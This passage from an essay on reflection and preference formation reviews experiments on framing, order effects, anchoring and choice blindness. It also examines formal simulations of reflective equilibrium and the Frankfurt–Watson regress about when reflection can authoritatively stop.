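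People can make their choices consistent each time they reflect on them without converging on a stable preference. Suppose a student picks the safe plan when the choice is presented in one format and the risky plan when it is presented in another. On Monday she notices the conflict and settles on the safe plan for both. A month later she gives the same conflicting answers, notices the conflict again, and settles on the risky plan for both.

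Benjamin and colleagues also compared each student's answers across the two sessions. Before revision, 68.1 per cent of answers matched, and after the revisions in each session, 72.2 per cent did. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the best evidence in this literature that people who reflect on the same questions twice move towards the same answers. But it is small. Revision removed almost two thirds of the conflicts within a session, but only about an eighth of the disagreement between sessions.

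That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the returning students faced different sums of money the second time and might have had good reasons to answer differently. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent, so disagreement fell by about a fifth. Even after reflection in both sessions, 22.3 per cent of their answers still differed.

Many corrections also failed to last. The average number of circles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, but was back up to 0.8 when the students returned a few weeks later. They had sorted out the choices in front of them, but most had not formed a ranking they could apply to the next set. Conflicts between formats came back too, though less completely. Results from the first session alone would have greatly overstated how effective reflection was.

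Benjamin and colleagues note that the answers had not settled after eight rounds, and that they do not know whether more rounds would have helped. They expected students to revise towards what they had chosen in the simpler formats, but found no format that predicted the students' eventual answers. This matters because a common remedy for framing effects is to ask the question in its clearest form and trust the answer.

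Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge faults in the design. Students read on the screen that they had chosen one plan in one question "but" the other plan in another, wording that suggests an error. Each option also kept the same letter across question formats, so a student could have made her answers agree by matching letters. All the choices were hypothetical, and retirement was more than forty years away for most of the students.

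### Order and framing effects among experts

The students were new to the questions. If experience with a question protects people from the influence of order and wording, professional philosophers should be well protected when they judge famous moral cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this by giving philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. The cases raised questions such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether intended harm is worse than harm that is merely foreseen. The order affected all the groups to a similar degree.

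Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked the philosophers about the general principles behind the cases. The order in which the philosophers had read the cases substantially influenced which principles they endorsed. This matters for reflective equilibrium, which uses principles to correct unreliable judgments about cases. A philosopher who judges the cases and then accepts a principle that fits her judgments has coherent views, but she might have reached different, equally coherent views if she had read the cases in the other order.

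Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether time to reflect reduces the effects of order and framing on philosophers' judgments. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Neither the delay nor expertise on the issues in question reduced the effects. The cases included versions of the trolley problem, in which one person may have to die to save several others, and a scenario in which officials choose between two responses to an epidemic. In the standard version of that scenario, more people accept a gamble when the description gives the number of deaths than when it gives the number of lives saved, although the outcomes are identical. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest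 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

A short delay with a hint is a weak form of reflection, and a philosopher who spent a month on the question might do better. But the hint was to do what advocates of reflection recommend, and it made no measurable difference. The results are also group-level and do not show how many individuals the order affected, or whether those people would have held the same views a year later.

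Other experiments have reduced framing effects more. Benjamin and colleagues review two studies in which people wrote down reasons before choosing between responses described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Writing down reasons eliminated the effect of the description in one study and only reduced it in the other. In two further studies, some people saw both descriptions at once. The share of them who accepted the gamble fell between the shares among people who saw only one description. Druckman, who ran one of these studies, took this middle figure to represent preferences unaffected by framing. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, who ran the other, said only that the combined description may be more helpful because it draws attention to both sides. Their caution seems right, since the same figure would result if half the readers attended to the lives saved and the other half to the deaths.

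### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed that people can rank goods consistently, and in the same order as other people, without having settled what the goods are worth to them. They asked MBA students to turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price in dollars, and to say whether they would buy various goods at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each item, knowing that they might have to buy it. Those whose numbers were in the highest fifth typically offered about three times as much as those in the lowest fifth. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

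In another experiment, Ariely and his colleagues paid people to listen to unpleasant sounds, after first asking whether they would do so for an arbitrary sum. People demanded more for longer sounds, but those first asked about a higher sum kept demanding more than the others as they went on listening and naming prices. Each person's prices were consistent with one another but depended on an initial sum that had nothing to do with the sound.

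Later experiments have generally found smaller effects of arbitrary numbers on prices, and some have found hardly any, so the threefold difference should not be taken as typical. Whatever the size of the effect, a test that checks only for conflicts among a person's answers would not detect a problem with someone who demanded 40, 60 and 80 cents to listen to three lengths of noise, or with someone who demanded 60, 90 and 120.

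Choice-blindness experiments change what people believe they have already said. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked people for their opinions on political issues, secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position, and showed them to the participants. People corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also argued for the positions they supposedly held. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 produced the same results.

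Giving reasons is a central part of reflection, and here it strengthened an attitude that the experimenters had planted. Reasoning may not always have this effect, since participants with better analytical skills were more likely to notice the alterations. But the result shows that a person can sincerely defend a preference and still hold it a week later, even though it came from an event that she would not accept as a reason for it. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals would not exclude influences like these, because an arbitrary number or an altered answer can be described briefly.

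### Discovered and constructed preferences

Economists and psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions from such findings. The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences that "only become known to the individual with thought and experience", in a formulation Benjamin and colleagues quote. On this view, early answers are inconsistent because people are still finding out what they want. If Plott is right, different descriptions and orders should matter less as people learn, and their answers should converge.

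Some psychologists think that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic and Lichtenstein provided early evidence for this in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. In three experiments, people chose between a bet with a better chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, and later stated a price for each. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. They seem to set a price by starting from the size of the prize and adjusting, but to give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. If a person has a different preference for each way of asking, more careful measurement will not reveal which is the real one.

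Experience removes some of these reversals. Cox and Grether (1996) found that they disappeared in market-like experiments with competition and feedback, and took this as support for Plott. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that the effect depends on the kind of market experience, and that market experience can also produce new inconsistencies. Benjamin and colleagues report that when people make the same choices over several rounds, their choices usually become more consistent with standard theory, in some cases only if they see how the gambles turn out. Substantial deviations typically remain.

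Growing consistency does not favour either view, because people will become more consistent whether they are discovering a ranking or making one up and then sticking to it. The two views make different predictions about people who start from different descriptions or orders and then reflect. Here the rise in agreement from 68.1 to 72.2 per cent supports Plott, since there is no obvious reason why newly constructed preferences should match better after reflection than before. Memory probably does not explain the rise, because most of the students faced different amounts the second time, and Benjamin and colleagues found little sign that students were following a simple rule of thumb. The results on philosophers and on altered opinions support construction, although they concern moral and political questions rather than money. People may discover some preferences and construct others.

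The students' explanations fit that possibility. When they revised an answer and picked a reason from a list, 45.7 per cent of the time they said they had made a mistake when they first chose, and 38.4 per cent of the time they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as signs that the students endorsed the rule, and suggest that in the second case deliberation had helped them understand their preferences better. But taken literally, the second answer describes a change in what the students want, which is what a defender of constructed preferences would expect. When students had made circular choices among plans and declined to rank them, the most common reason was that they did not know what they preferred.

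People seem to discover most reliably that they want their preferences to have a certain form. They accept transitivity in advance, and they often change their choices when they learn that they have violated it. But wanting transitive preferences settles very little about what to prefer. Three options have six possible rankings without ties, and all six are transitive, so a person who removes every cycle from her choices still has not determined which ranking is hers.

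### How to test for path dependence

A direct test would need random assignment to different orders, repeated rounds of revision and a long follow-up, and none of these experiments combines all three. The philosophers received the cases in different orders but did not revise their views over several rounds. The Cornell students revised repeatedly and first saw the formats in different orders. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic difference in average attitudes to risk between the randomly assigned groups they compared. But averages can match even if individuals end up with different attitudes, and the study was not about whether the order of revisions mattered.

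A direct test could use the school law from the earlier example. All participants would first give their views on the law, on the values behind it, and on how much each value ought to count. Two groups would then read the two memoirs that moved the official in opposite directions, with a coin toss deciding which one each person read first. After each memoir, they would see any conflicts between their verdicts, principles and meta-preferences, and could revise whatever they liked. A third group would answer the same questions at the same intervals without reading anything, to show how much people's answers drift on their own.

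If 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other ended up supporting the law, at least 10 per cent of the participants, sampling error aside, would have reached a different verdict had they read the memoirs in the other order. An experiment with about 390 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, 86 per cent of the students invited back after a few weeks returned. At that rate, the experimenters would need to recruit about 450 people for each group, and more for a longer follow-up.

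The order can affect people's verdicts even when the totals are equal. Suppose 30 per cent of people always side with the first memoir they read, and another 30 per cent always side with the last. Support for the law would then be the same in both orders, although 60 per cent of the participants would have reached the opposite verdict in the other order. Experimenters could look for this by giving each person several unrelated questions of the same kind and checking whether she regularly sides with what she reads first or last.

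The experiment should run for a fixed number of rounds even if people stop changing their answers sooner, because they may start revising again. Participants would then read both memoirs again in the opposite order. If the gap between the groups closed, the original order would have had only a temporary effect. If the gap persisted, this would be evidence that people with the same starting views and the same information can settle on different views. The experimenters would need to ask again after a month and after a year, since the students' circles returned within weeks. These later questions would need to use new laws that raise the same conflict, since people can remember an old answer without still agreeing with it.

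Finally, each participant could read the reasons of people who had started with the other memoir and reached the opposite conclusion, and then revise once more. If the two groups came to agree, that would suggest they had disagreed earlier because they stopped reflecting too soon. If most people understood the other side's reasons but kept their own conclusions, more reflection of the same kind would probably not lead them to agree.

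## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

A researcher can repeatedly return a simulated agent to its earlier views and have it reflect again by another route, which is impossible with a person. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun modelled such an agent in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) to show that the method of reflective equilibrium is precise enough for a computer to carry out. Later studies have used the model to count the end states that can be reached from one starting point. The agent revises judgments and principles but has no preferences about its own preferences, so the results bear only indirectly on the official's case.

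### Commitments, theories and a score

The model has a fixed list of sentences on some topic, the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences, and her commitments may be inconsistent given the arguments, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles. It must be consistent given all the arguments, and it implies its own principles and everything that follows from them.

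Three measures, each at most 1, determine how good her position is. N is the number of sentences, counting each sentence and its negation as one.

- Account is how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (D/N)². D grows by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies and on which she has no view.
- Systematicity rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m the number of sentences they imply.
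- Faithfulness is how far she has kept her original commitments. It equals 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of original commitments that she has dropped or now denies.

Her total score is a weighted sum of the three, and the modeller chooses the weights, which add up to 1. In each round she first holds her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score. She then holds that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. In both steps she keeps what she has unless another option scores higher, and if several new options tie for best, she picks one at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

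Beisbart, Betz and Brun say that an agent is in full reflective equilibrium if no other position would score higher and her theory implies exactly the sentences she accepts. Reaching a fixed point does not guarantee either condition.

### One revision worked by hand

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five. Three are verdicts on particular cases: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters (the judge verdict), a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five (the switch verdict), and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five (the bridge verdict). The fourth is a general rule that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. The rule implies the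 judge and bridge verdicts and contradicts the switch verdict.

Suppose the agent accepts all three verdicts and has no view on the rule. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. She first looks for a theory. The rule alone contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence on which she has no view, so D is 1.3 and account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because the theory has a single principle. Faithfulness is also 1 because she has not yet changed any commitment. The weighted total is about 0.942.

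She could instead adopt her three verdicts as three principles. They imply that the rule is false, but she has no view on the rule, so D is only 0.3 and account rises to 0.994. But systematicity drops to 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75, and the total is 0.909. No other theory does better than the rule, so she adopts it.

Next she revises her commitments. If she accepts the rule and denies the switch verdict, account is 1, faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375, and her total is 0.994. If she accepts the rule but keeps the switch verdict, the total is 0.966. So she gives up the switch verdict, and a further round changes nothing. This is a full equilibrium, the result Freivogel reports.

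The outcome changes if the weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which Freivogel also uses elsewhere in his study. In the first step the rule now scores 0.926 and the list of three verdicts scores 0.946, so she adopts the list. She then rejects the rule and stops with a score of 0.95. Accepting the rule and denying the switch verdict would still score 0.994, but she cannot reach that position because she would have to change her theory and her commitments together, and either change alone would lower her score.

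### How often the agent reaches the best position

The process always ends, whatever the weights, because every change raises a fixed score and the number of positions is finite. Beisbart, Betz and Brun also prove that each full equilibrium can be reached from some starting point, but this is a weak guarantee, because in their proof the agent starts with the commitments of that equilibrium.

One set of 500 simulations tested how good the end states are. The runs started from random commitments and used seven sentences, one set of arguments, and weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In 95 per cent of them the agent ended at a position that no other could beat, and 75 per cent of these positions were full equilibria, so about 71 per cent of all runs ended in full equilibrium. Another 500 runs used four particular starting points and random weights. Of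 these, 88 per cent ended at a position that no other could beat, and 65 per cent of those positions were full equilibria, or about 57 per cent of the runs.

Freivogel's much larger study had less favourable results. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave the agent two random starting points for each. Of these 26,000 starts, 13,621 (52 per cent) led to at least one full equilibrium. He had chosen the weights (0.55, 0.35 and 0.10) after searching for values that would make full equilibria common. Even so, the agent often stops without reaching what the model counts as justification, although it has explicit standards and compares every possible theory at every step.

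### One starting point with several end states

The same agent can reach different conclusions when two options tie. In one of Beisbart, Betz and Brun's examples, the agent accepts five judgments, A to E, and has no view on two principles. One principle implies A, B and C and contradicts D, and the other implies C, D and E and contradicts B. The principles are equally attractive, so the agent picks one at random.

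In the run they describe, she adopts the principle that favours D, adds A to her theory as a principle, and then denies B. Her theory and commitments now match exactly, so she appears to have finished. But removing A from her theory raises her score, and then giving up her belief in A raises it again. She loses A because her theory is tidier without it, even though nothing in the theory contradicted it, much as Armstrong feared people would lose values. If the random choice had gone the other way, she would have ended up accepting B and denying D.

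Freivogel followed every branch that such ties create. Of the 13,621 starts that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77 per cent) led to only one. The remaining 23 per cent led to two or more, which is path dependence in the strict sense, because the agent had the same starting commitments, arguments and weights each time. Freivogel left out branches that end short of full equilibrium, so some of the 77 per cent may have other end states.

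Freivogel also points out that ties are the only source of path dependence in the model. The agent considers all her commitments at once, so she never has to choose which conflict to deal with first, which was the difficulty Bonevac raised for real people. The outcome for someone who resolves one conflict at a time could therefore depend more on the path she takes than these figures suggest. Freivogel also expects larger problems to produce more ties. He cites Rechnitzer's detailed application of the method to whether to adopt a precautionary principle, which involves more than a hundred elements, compared with seven in the simulations.

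### How the weights change the results

Faithfulness measures how well the agent's current commitments preserve her original ones. The comparison is always with the original commitments, so drifting away from them in small steps still lowers faithfulness. Dropping an original commitment lowers it as much as denying that commitment, while adding new commitments doesn't lower it at all. Beisbart, Betz and Brun include faithfulness because the original commitments may have some credibility of their own, and because an agent who abandoned too many of them would have changed the subject.

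Faithfulness lowers her score when she moves away from her original commitments, but it doesn't limit how far she can move. Because the measure uses squares, each departure lowers it more than the last. With seven sentences, the first original commitment she gives up lowers faithfulness by about 0.02, the second by 0.06 and the third by 0.10. At a weight of 0.10, giving up the first lowers her total score by only 0.002. If faithfulness had no weight and account had some, she would come to believe whatever her current theory implied, whereas if faithfulness had all the weight, she would never change her mind. Critics have long accused reflective equilibrium of being too conservative, and in this model how conservative it is depends on the weight someone chooses for faithfulness.

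Freivogel repeated his study with other weights. In addition to the paired starts, he ran the agent from all 2,186 possible starting positions in each of 30 sets of arguments. The last column below gives the median number of different full equilibria the agent reached.

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Starts with only one equilibrium | Pairs of starts with the same equilibrium | Different equilibria from all starts |
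|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

The first column of percentages covers only starts that reach a full equilibrium, and the second covers only pairs in which each start has exactly one full equilibrium. The weights strongly affect the total number of end states but hardly affect whether a given start has only one. The total rises as the weight of systematicity falls, and it is almost the same in the two rows where that weight is 0.20. Pairs of starts agree least often when faithfulness has the most weight, which makes sense because faithfulness preserves their initial differences. The weights add up to 1, so none can change on its own, and five settings are too few to separate their effects properly.

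In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model and several variants under a wider range of conditions than the 2021 paper, which had relied mainly on one illustrative example (*Introduction*). As one would expect, raising the weight of a measure produces more end states that maximise it (*Summary*).

They also prove a result about linear variants, in which the measures fall in direct proportion to the number of mismatches. If account weighs more than faithfulness, the theory in the best position always implies exactly what the agent believes. This is because bringing a stray commitment into line with the theory raises account by 1/N and lowers faithfulness by at most 1/N, which is a net gain when account has the larger weight. Lowering the weight on faithfulness from 0.31 to 0.29, with the weight on account fixed at 0.30, could therefore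 determine whether the agent keeps a conviction that her theory cannot accommodate.

### Agreement between people

Two people can each have only one possible end state and still end up disagreeing. With Freivogel's main weights, there were 2,444 pairs of starting points in which each starting point had exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of these pairs, or 27 per cent.

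Reflection brought the pairs somewhat closer. Freivogel counts two positions as compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent before reflection to 31 per cent afterwards. Part of this increase comes from agents removing contradictions from their own views, because a starting position that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other. Reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

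Freivogel uses the results to answer critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. In the typical set of arguments, 870 different starting positions led to only 22 different full equilibria, but in all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some equilibrium and so was its negation. The range was much narrower for an agent with a given starting point. Only 8 of 30,879 individual simulations had end states that together included every sentence and its negation.

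Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which agents encounter cases one at a time. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. An agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which another case can differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. For some cases, the agent has an intuition that she should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the case.

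Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every agent reaches an equilibrium. An agent never reconsiders a case she has classified, and if she postpones a case, she ignores her intuition about it when it comes up again. They then simulated groups of ten agents who did not communicate. When the agents began with different principles, the group usually reached close to ten different equilibria.

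Agents who began with the same principle also diverged, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases. Each intuition can conflict with an agent's principle, and she can often resolve the conflict in several ways. Suppose that, in a version with four features, an agent's central case is YYYN and she accepts cases that differ from it in at most one feature. She then has the intuition that she should accept NYYY, which differs in two. She can move her central case to NYYN or to YYYY. These changes are equally small, but they lead her to treat later cases differently.

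The groups did best at reaching agreement when the agents shared a starting principle, the order of cases, the number of intuitions, their habits for resolving conflicts and a ranking of which features matter most. Agents with the same principle, intuitions and order of cases could still end up disagreeing, because small random differences in how they handled conflicts were enough to separate them. If such agents never communicate, they are in effect repeated runs of one person, so this result also concerns path dependence. Seeing the cases in different orders separated the agents further.

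Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance ended in fewer equilibria than those who mostly changed their central case. This greater agreement was not always a good sign, because some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their reasoning would converge more reliably, but they did not test this.

### From judgments to preferences

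The official could write many of her views as sentences that the model could handle, such as "irreversible losses should count for more than reversible ones". But the model's agent either accepts a sentence or does not, whereas the official cares about culture and freedom to different degrees. Beisbart, Betz and Brun say that they could easily add strengths to the commitments. It would be harder to add experiences that change what she cares about, such as the memoirs that moved her in opposite directions, because the list of sentences and the arguments between them stay fixed.

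Systematicity is also harder to defend for preferences. If a theory covers many judgments with one principle, it may have captured what they have in common, which is a reason to trust it over a stray judgment that does not fit. But if a woman loves her sister, chess and the sea, the lack of a principle connecting them does not make her love for any of them less wise. Giving systematicity no weight would remove this objection, but the table suggests that she would then have many more possible end states. Of the measures in Freivogel's results, systematicity therefore limits the outcomes most but is the hardest to justify applying to what people care about.

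We can infer little about real people from the percentages, since the arguments and starting points were mostly random. The examples with several end states are more relevant, because they arise even for an agent who has explicit standards, makes no mistakes and can survey every option. People have vaguer standards and less capacity to compare options, and Freivogel sees little hope that they would do better at reaching a unique result.

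### Letting the agent revise the weights

The model differs most from the official's situation in that the agent cannot revise the measure by which she judges herself. A modeller could add the meta-preference "Simplicity should matter less to me" to the list of sentences, but the agent could accept it and still put the same weight on systematicity as before. Beisbart, Betz and Brun suggest that the method might require particular weights, that the weights might depend on the topic, or that each agent might choose her own. They warn that in the last case the method would give little specific advice and might seem quite arbitrary.

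To make the weights revisable, a modeller would have to include them in the agent's position, alongside her commitments and theory. The modeller would also need a rule that translates accepted sentences into numbers, since "less" could mean a drop from 0.35 to 0.30 or to 0.05. Finally, the agent would need a standard other than her own score for deciding when to change a weight. If she could choose whichever weights gave her the highest score, she could put all the weight on faithfulness, score a perfect 1 with her original commitments, and never revise anything.

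The proof that the process ends would no longer apply, because the proof compares all positions by the same score. Suppose the agent in the trolley example returns to her three original verdicts whenever she changes her weights. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, she ends up with the general rule. She is troubled at having sacrificed the switch verdict, so she shifts weight from systematicity to account, making the weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Starting again, she ends up with a list of three separate verdicts. The list seems to her to explain nothing, so she shifts the weight back, and the cycle repeats.

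If she continues from her current position instead, the order in which she adopts the weights can matter. Suppose she begins with 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, reaches the list of three verdicts, and then changes permanently to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. A theory with two principles now scores higher than one with three, so she removes either the judge verdict or the bridge verdict from her theory, and then stops believing it. In the next round she does the same with the other one. She ends up believing only that the bystander may divert the trolley and that the general rule is false. Had she started from the same verdicts but used the final weights from the beginning, she would have accepted the rule and concluded that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

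A modeller could restore the guarantee that the process ends by limiting the number of changes to the weights, because the original proof applies again after the last change. She would then be deciding when the agent must stop reconsidering its standards. She could also judge every change by a further score that is fixed, which would give the agent a standard it can never reconsider.

Sometimes the agent does not have to settle the weights. Beisbart, Betz and Brun prove that if several sets of weights make exactly the same positions best, so does every mixture of them. In the trolley example, both sets make the general rule the best position, so an agent who was unsure only how to mix them could accept the rule without choosing a mixture. But she would still have to decide which sets of weights to take seriously, and she would have to compare all the positions directly, because the step-by-step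 process can miss the best one.

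## Whether declaring an equilibrium stops the regress by fiat

A modeller who lets a simulated agent revise its own standards has to say when the revising ends, and a person who reflects on her values seems to be in the same position. Suppose the official gives freedom a weight of 0.6, finds that further thought doesn't change it, and says that this is what she values on reflection. A colleague asks why that settles the matter. She can describe how she reflected, but he can then ask why reflecting in that way should decide what she values, and any answer she gives will be another view of hers that he can question. If she ends the exchange by announcing that she is in equilibrium, she seems to have settled the question by fiat.

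Set out in steps, the charge is this:

1. An end state has authority over what a person values only if the procedure that led to it has authority.
2. No truth about value exists apart from people's attitudes, so the procedure must get its authority from the attitudes of the person concerned.
3. Her actual attitudes cannot supply it, because they conflict and may be mistaken.
4. Her idealised attitudes, meaning those she would have after improving her information and reasoning, cannot supply it either. They depend on an idealisation procedure, and the question was which procedure to trust.
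5. So wherever reflection stops, somebody has decided that it should stop there.

The argument is about authority, not just a shortage of time, and it would apply even if reflection always reached a fixed point. Someone who calculates pi to a hundred places and stops has also made a decision, but the next digit is the same whether or not she calculates it. If the argument is right, there is no similarly fixed answer left to find when the official stops.

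### Authority without a procedure

One could deny that a person's values get their authority from any procedure. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, identifies them with the principles and ends that, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, she would put forward as defining a good and defensible life. They make up the standpoint from which she judges everything else. She can reject some of them only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all at once, she would have nothing left to judge with. This explains why people can speak for themselves before they have finished reflecting. But "cool" and "without deceiving herself" already describe a modestly idealised condition, and someone could object that anger at an injustice shows a person what she cares about better than calm does.

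Authority might also come from the person's initial convictions. Knight reports Catherine Elgin's view that these deserve some presumption in their favour, since a position may be coherent only because the person has ignored whatever did not fit. This would help with Armstrong's objection in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that the usual test of an end state, whether the person in it still wants to change, leaves out her original values. Comparing her final values with her original ones would reveal the loss of a value such as freedom. But the comparison has to let her outgrow some of her early views, so somebody must judge which losses were improvements.

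Both replies show that a person's values can have some authority before she reflects. Neither explains how reflection could add to that authority, though people usually assume it does when they say that someone would value a thing "on reflection". Reflection can add authority only if the procedure is worth trusting.

### What a moral realist would say

A moral realist believes that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks about them. On this view, a procedure has authority to the extent that it leads people to the truth, so its authority doesn't have to come from anyone's attitudes. If the loss of a language is worse than some years of unwanted schooling, an official whose reflection settles on the opposite view is wrong, however stable her view is.

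Realists can accept that careful people reach different equilibria. Knight points out that a belief may become better justified as it comes to fit the rest of what a person has considered, even if the method does not track the truth perfectly. But realists must still explain why reflection should lead towards the truth at all. Knight cites an objection by Richard Brandt, who saw no reason to think that people's initial opinions are credible just because they hold them. If they are not, making them coherent may only produce a coherent fiction. Some realists also hold that facts about value have no effects in the physical world. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if opinions shaped by evolution and upbringing matched those facts. Armstrong remarks that realists might welcome a test that leaves out a person's starting values if such processes did not have many possible end states.

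If realism were true, the official would still have only her own judgment to rely on, but by stopping she would be betting that she had found the right answer, and she could be wrong. She couldn't be wrong in this way if she were settling the matter by fiat, because her decision would make the answer right.

One can also deny that there are truths about value and still claim that everyone should use one procedure, such as acquiring full information. This works well for mistakes about means. Suppose the official backs the law because she thinks 4,000 children speak the language, when there are only 40, too few for the law to save it. She wanted to save the language, so the correction helps her by her own standards. But facts alone do not determine how to weigh two things that she values for their own sake. A rule borrowed from an inquiry that does have right answers may lose its justification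 here. For example, if simplicity counts in physics because simple theories are more often true, that gives no reason to count it in ethics when there are no truths about value to find.

### What present attitudes can settle

Without an independent truth, the obvious source of authority is what the person already thinks about how she should change, but then we need to explain why these meta-preferences should take priority over her other preferences. Suppose a benefits officer pities the people whose claims she refuses, and wishes she did not, because she considers pity unprofessional. If her meta-preferences automatically correct her other preferences, she will lose her pity. Most people would find that troubling, yet they would approve if the same procedure rid a colleague of spite towards a rival because he wanted to be free of it. In both cases one desire conflicts with another, and the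 fact that one is about the other does not explain why it should take priority. The colleague's wish may deserve priority because kindness is better than spite, but that reason does not depend on the wish being a meta-preference.

A demand for consistency raises the same problem. Consistency is one of many things a person may care about. If she can be consistent only by giving up three attachments, someone has to explain why consistency matters more than all three.

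People treat their views about how to reflect as open to correction. The official may have believed in rule C, which gives up the weaker of two conflicting values, until she saw that it would leave her with no concern for freedom. She can reasonably take that as an objection to the rule. If her present views about reflection fixed the procedure, and she judged everything else by that procedure, nothing could show that those views were mistaken. Similarly, a fervent believer may endorse a way of reflecting that never exposes him to contrary evidence, but few people would accept that this settles what he really values.

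Her views about how to reflect may also conflict, and then she needs some way to choose between them. Advising her to reflect doesn't give her one, just as advising a committee to vote doesn't help if its members disagree about how to vote.

Still, present attitudes can sometimes supply authority. The official would refuse to jail parents for speaking the minority language at home, whether she judged by culture, by freedom or by her rule about irreversible losses. Because these attitudes all support the same choice, nobody has to decide which should govern the others. The argument applies only where her attitudes conflict over what to do.

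### Frankfurt's regress and Watson's objection

Philosophers had an earlier version of this dispute, about the will. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt contrasts an unwilling addict, who wants to act on his desire to abstain rather than on his craving, with a wanton, who never considers whether he wants to act on his craving. Frankfurt thought second-order volitions like the unwilling addict's explain how one desire can be more truly a person's own than another.

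Watson asked why the volition should have this special status. It is itself a desire, so adding it to the conflict only increases the number of contenders. The addict might not care which of his second-order volitions wins, and would then be a wanton one level up. A third-order volition would raise the same question.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem. In a passage that Watson quotes, he wrote that nothing except common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stops a person from refusing to identify with any desire until he has formed one at the next level. Frankfurt argued that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels, because the person has decided that no further question remains. Watson called this arbitrary, since it seems to mean only that the person refuses to go any higher. Piper, in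 *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, adds that a person cannot settle an open question just by deciding, however firmly, that none remains, and that running out of stamina gives no authority to the desire at which she gave up.

Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes two later replies. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt admitted that his account of commitment had been obscure, and compared a person evaluating her desires to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking for ever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating a desire when she finds no conflict about it and expects none.

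This largely answers Watson, because the stop now depends on a condition that may not hold. The official cannot meet it by being resolute if the two memoirs still pull her in opposite directions. The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect, though. If she adds a column three times and gets 1,274 each time, the agreement is evidence about a total that does not depend on her additions. But she may favour the same desire after each of three reflections only because she consulted the same attitudes each time.

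The expectation that no conflict will arise also needs support. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper considers a person who commits herself wholeheartedly because she expects never to have to revise her central desires. Piper argues that this commitment is unjustified if the person has not allowed for the risk that she is wrong. Frankfurt answered that taking such a risk can be reasonable. That seems right about marriage or a career, where waiting for certainty would mean never committing oneself. But it justifies making the commitment without showing that she has correctly identified what she values.

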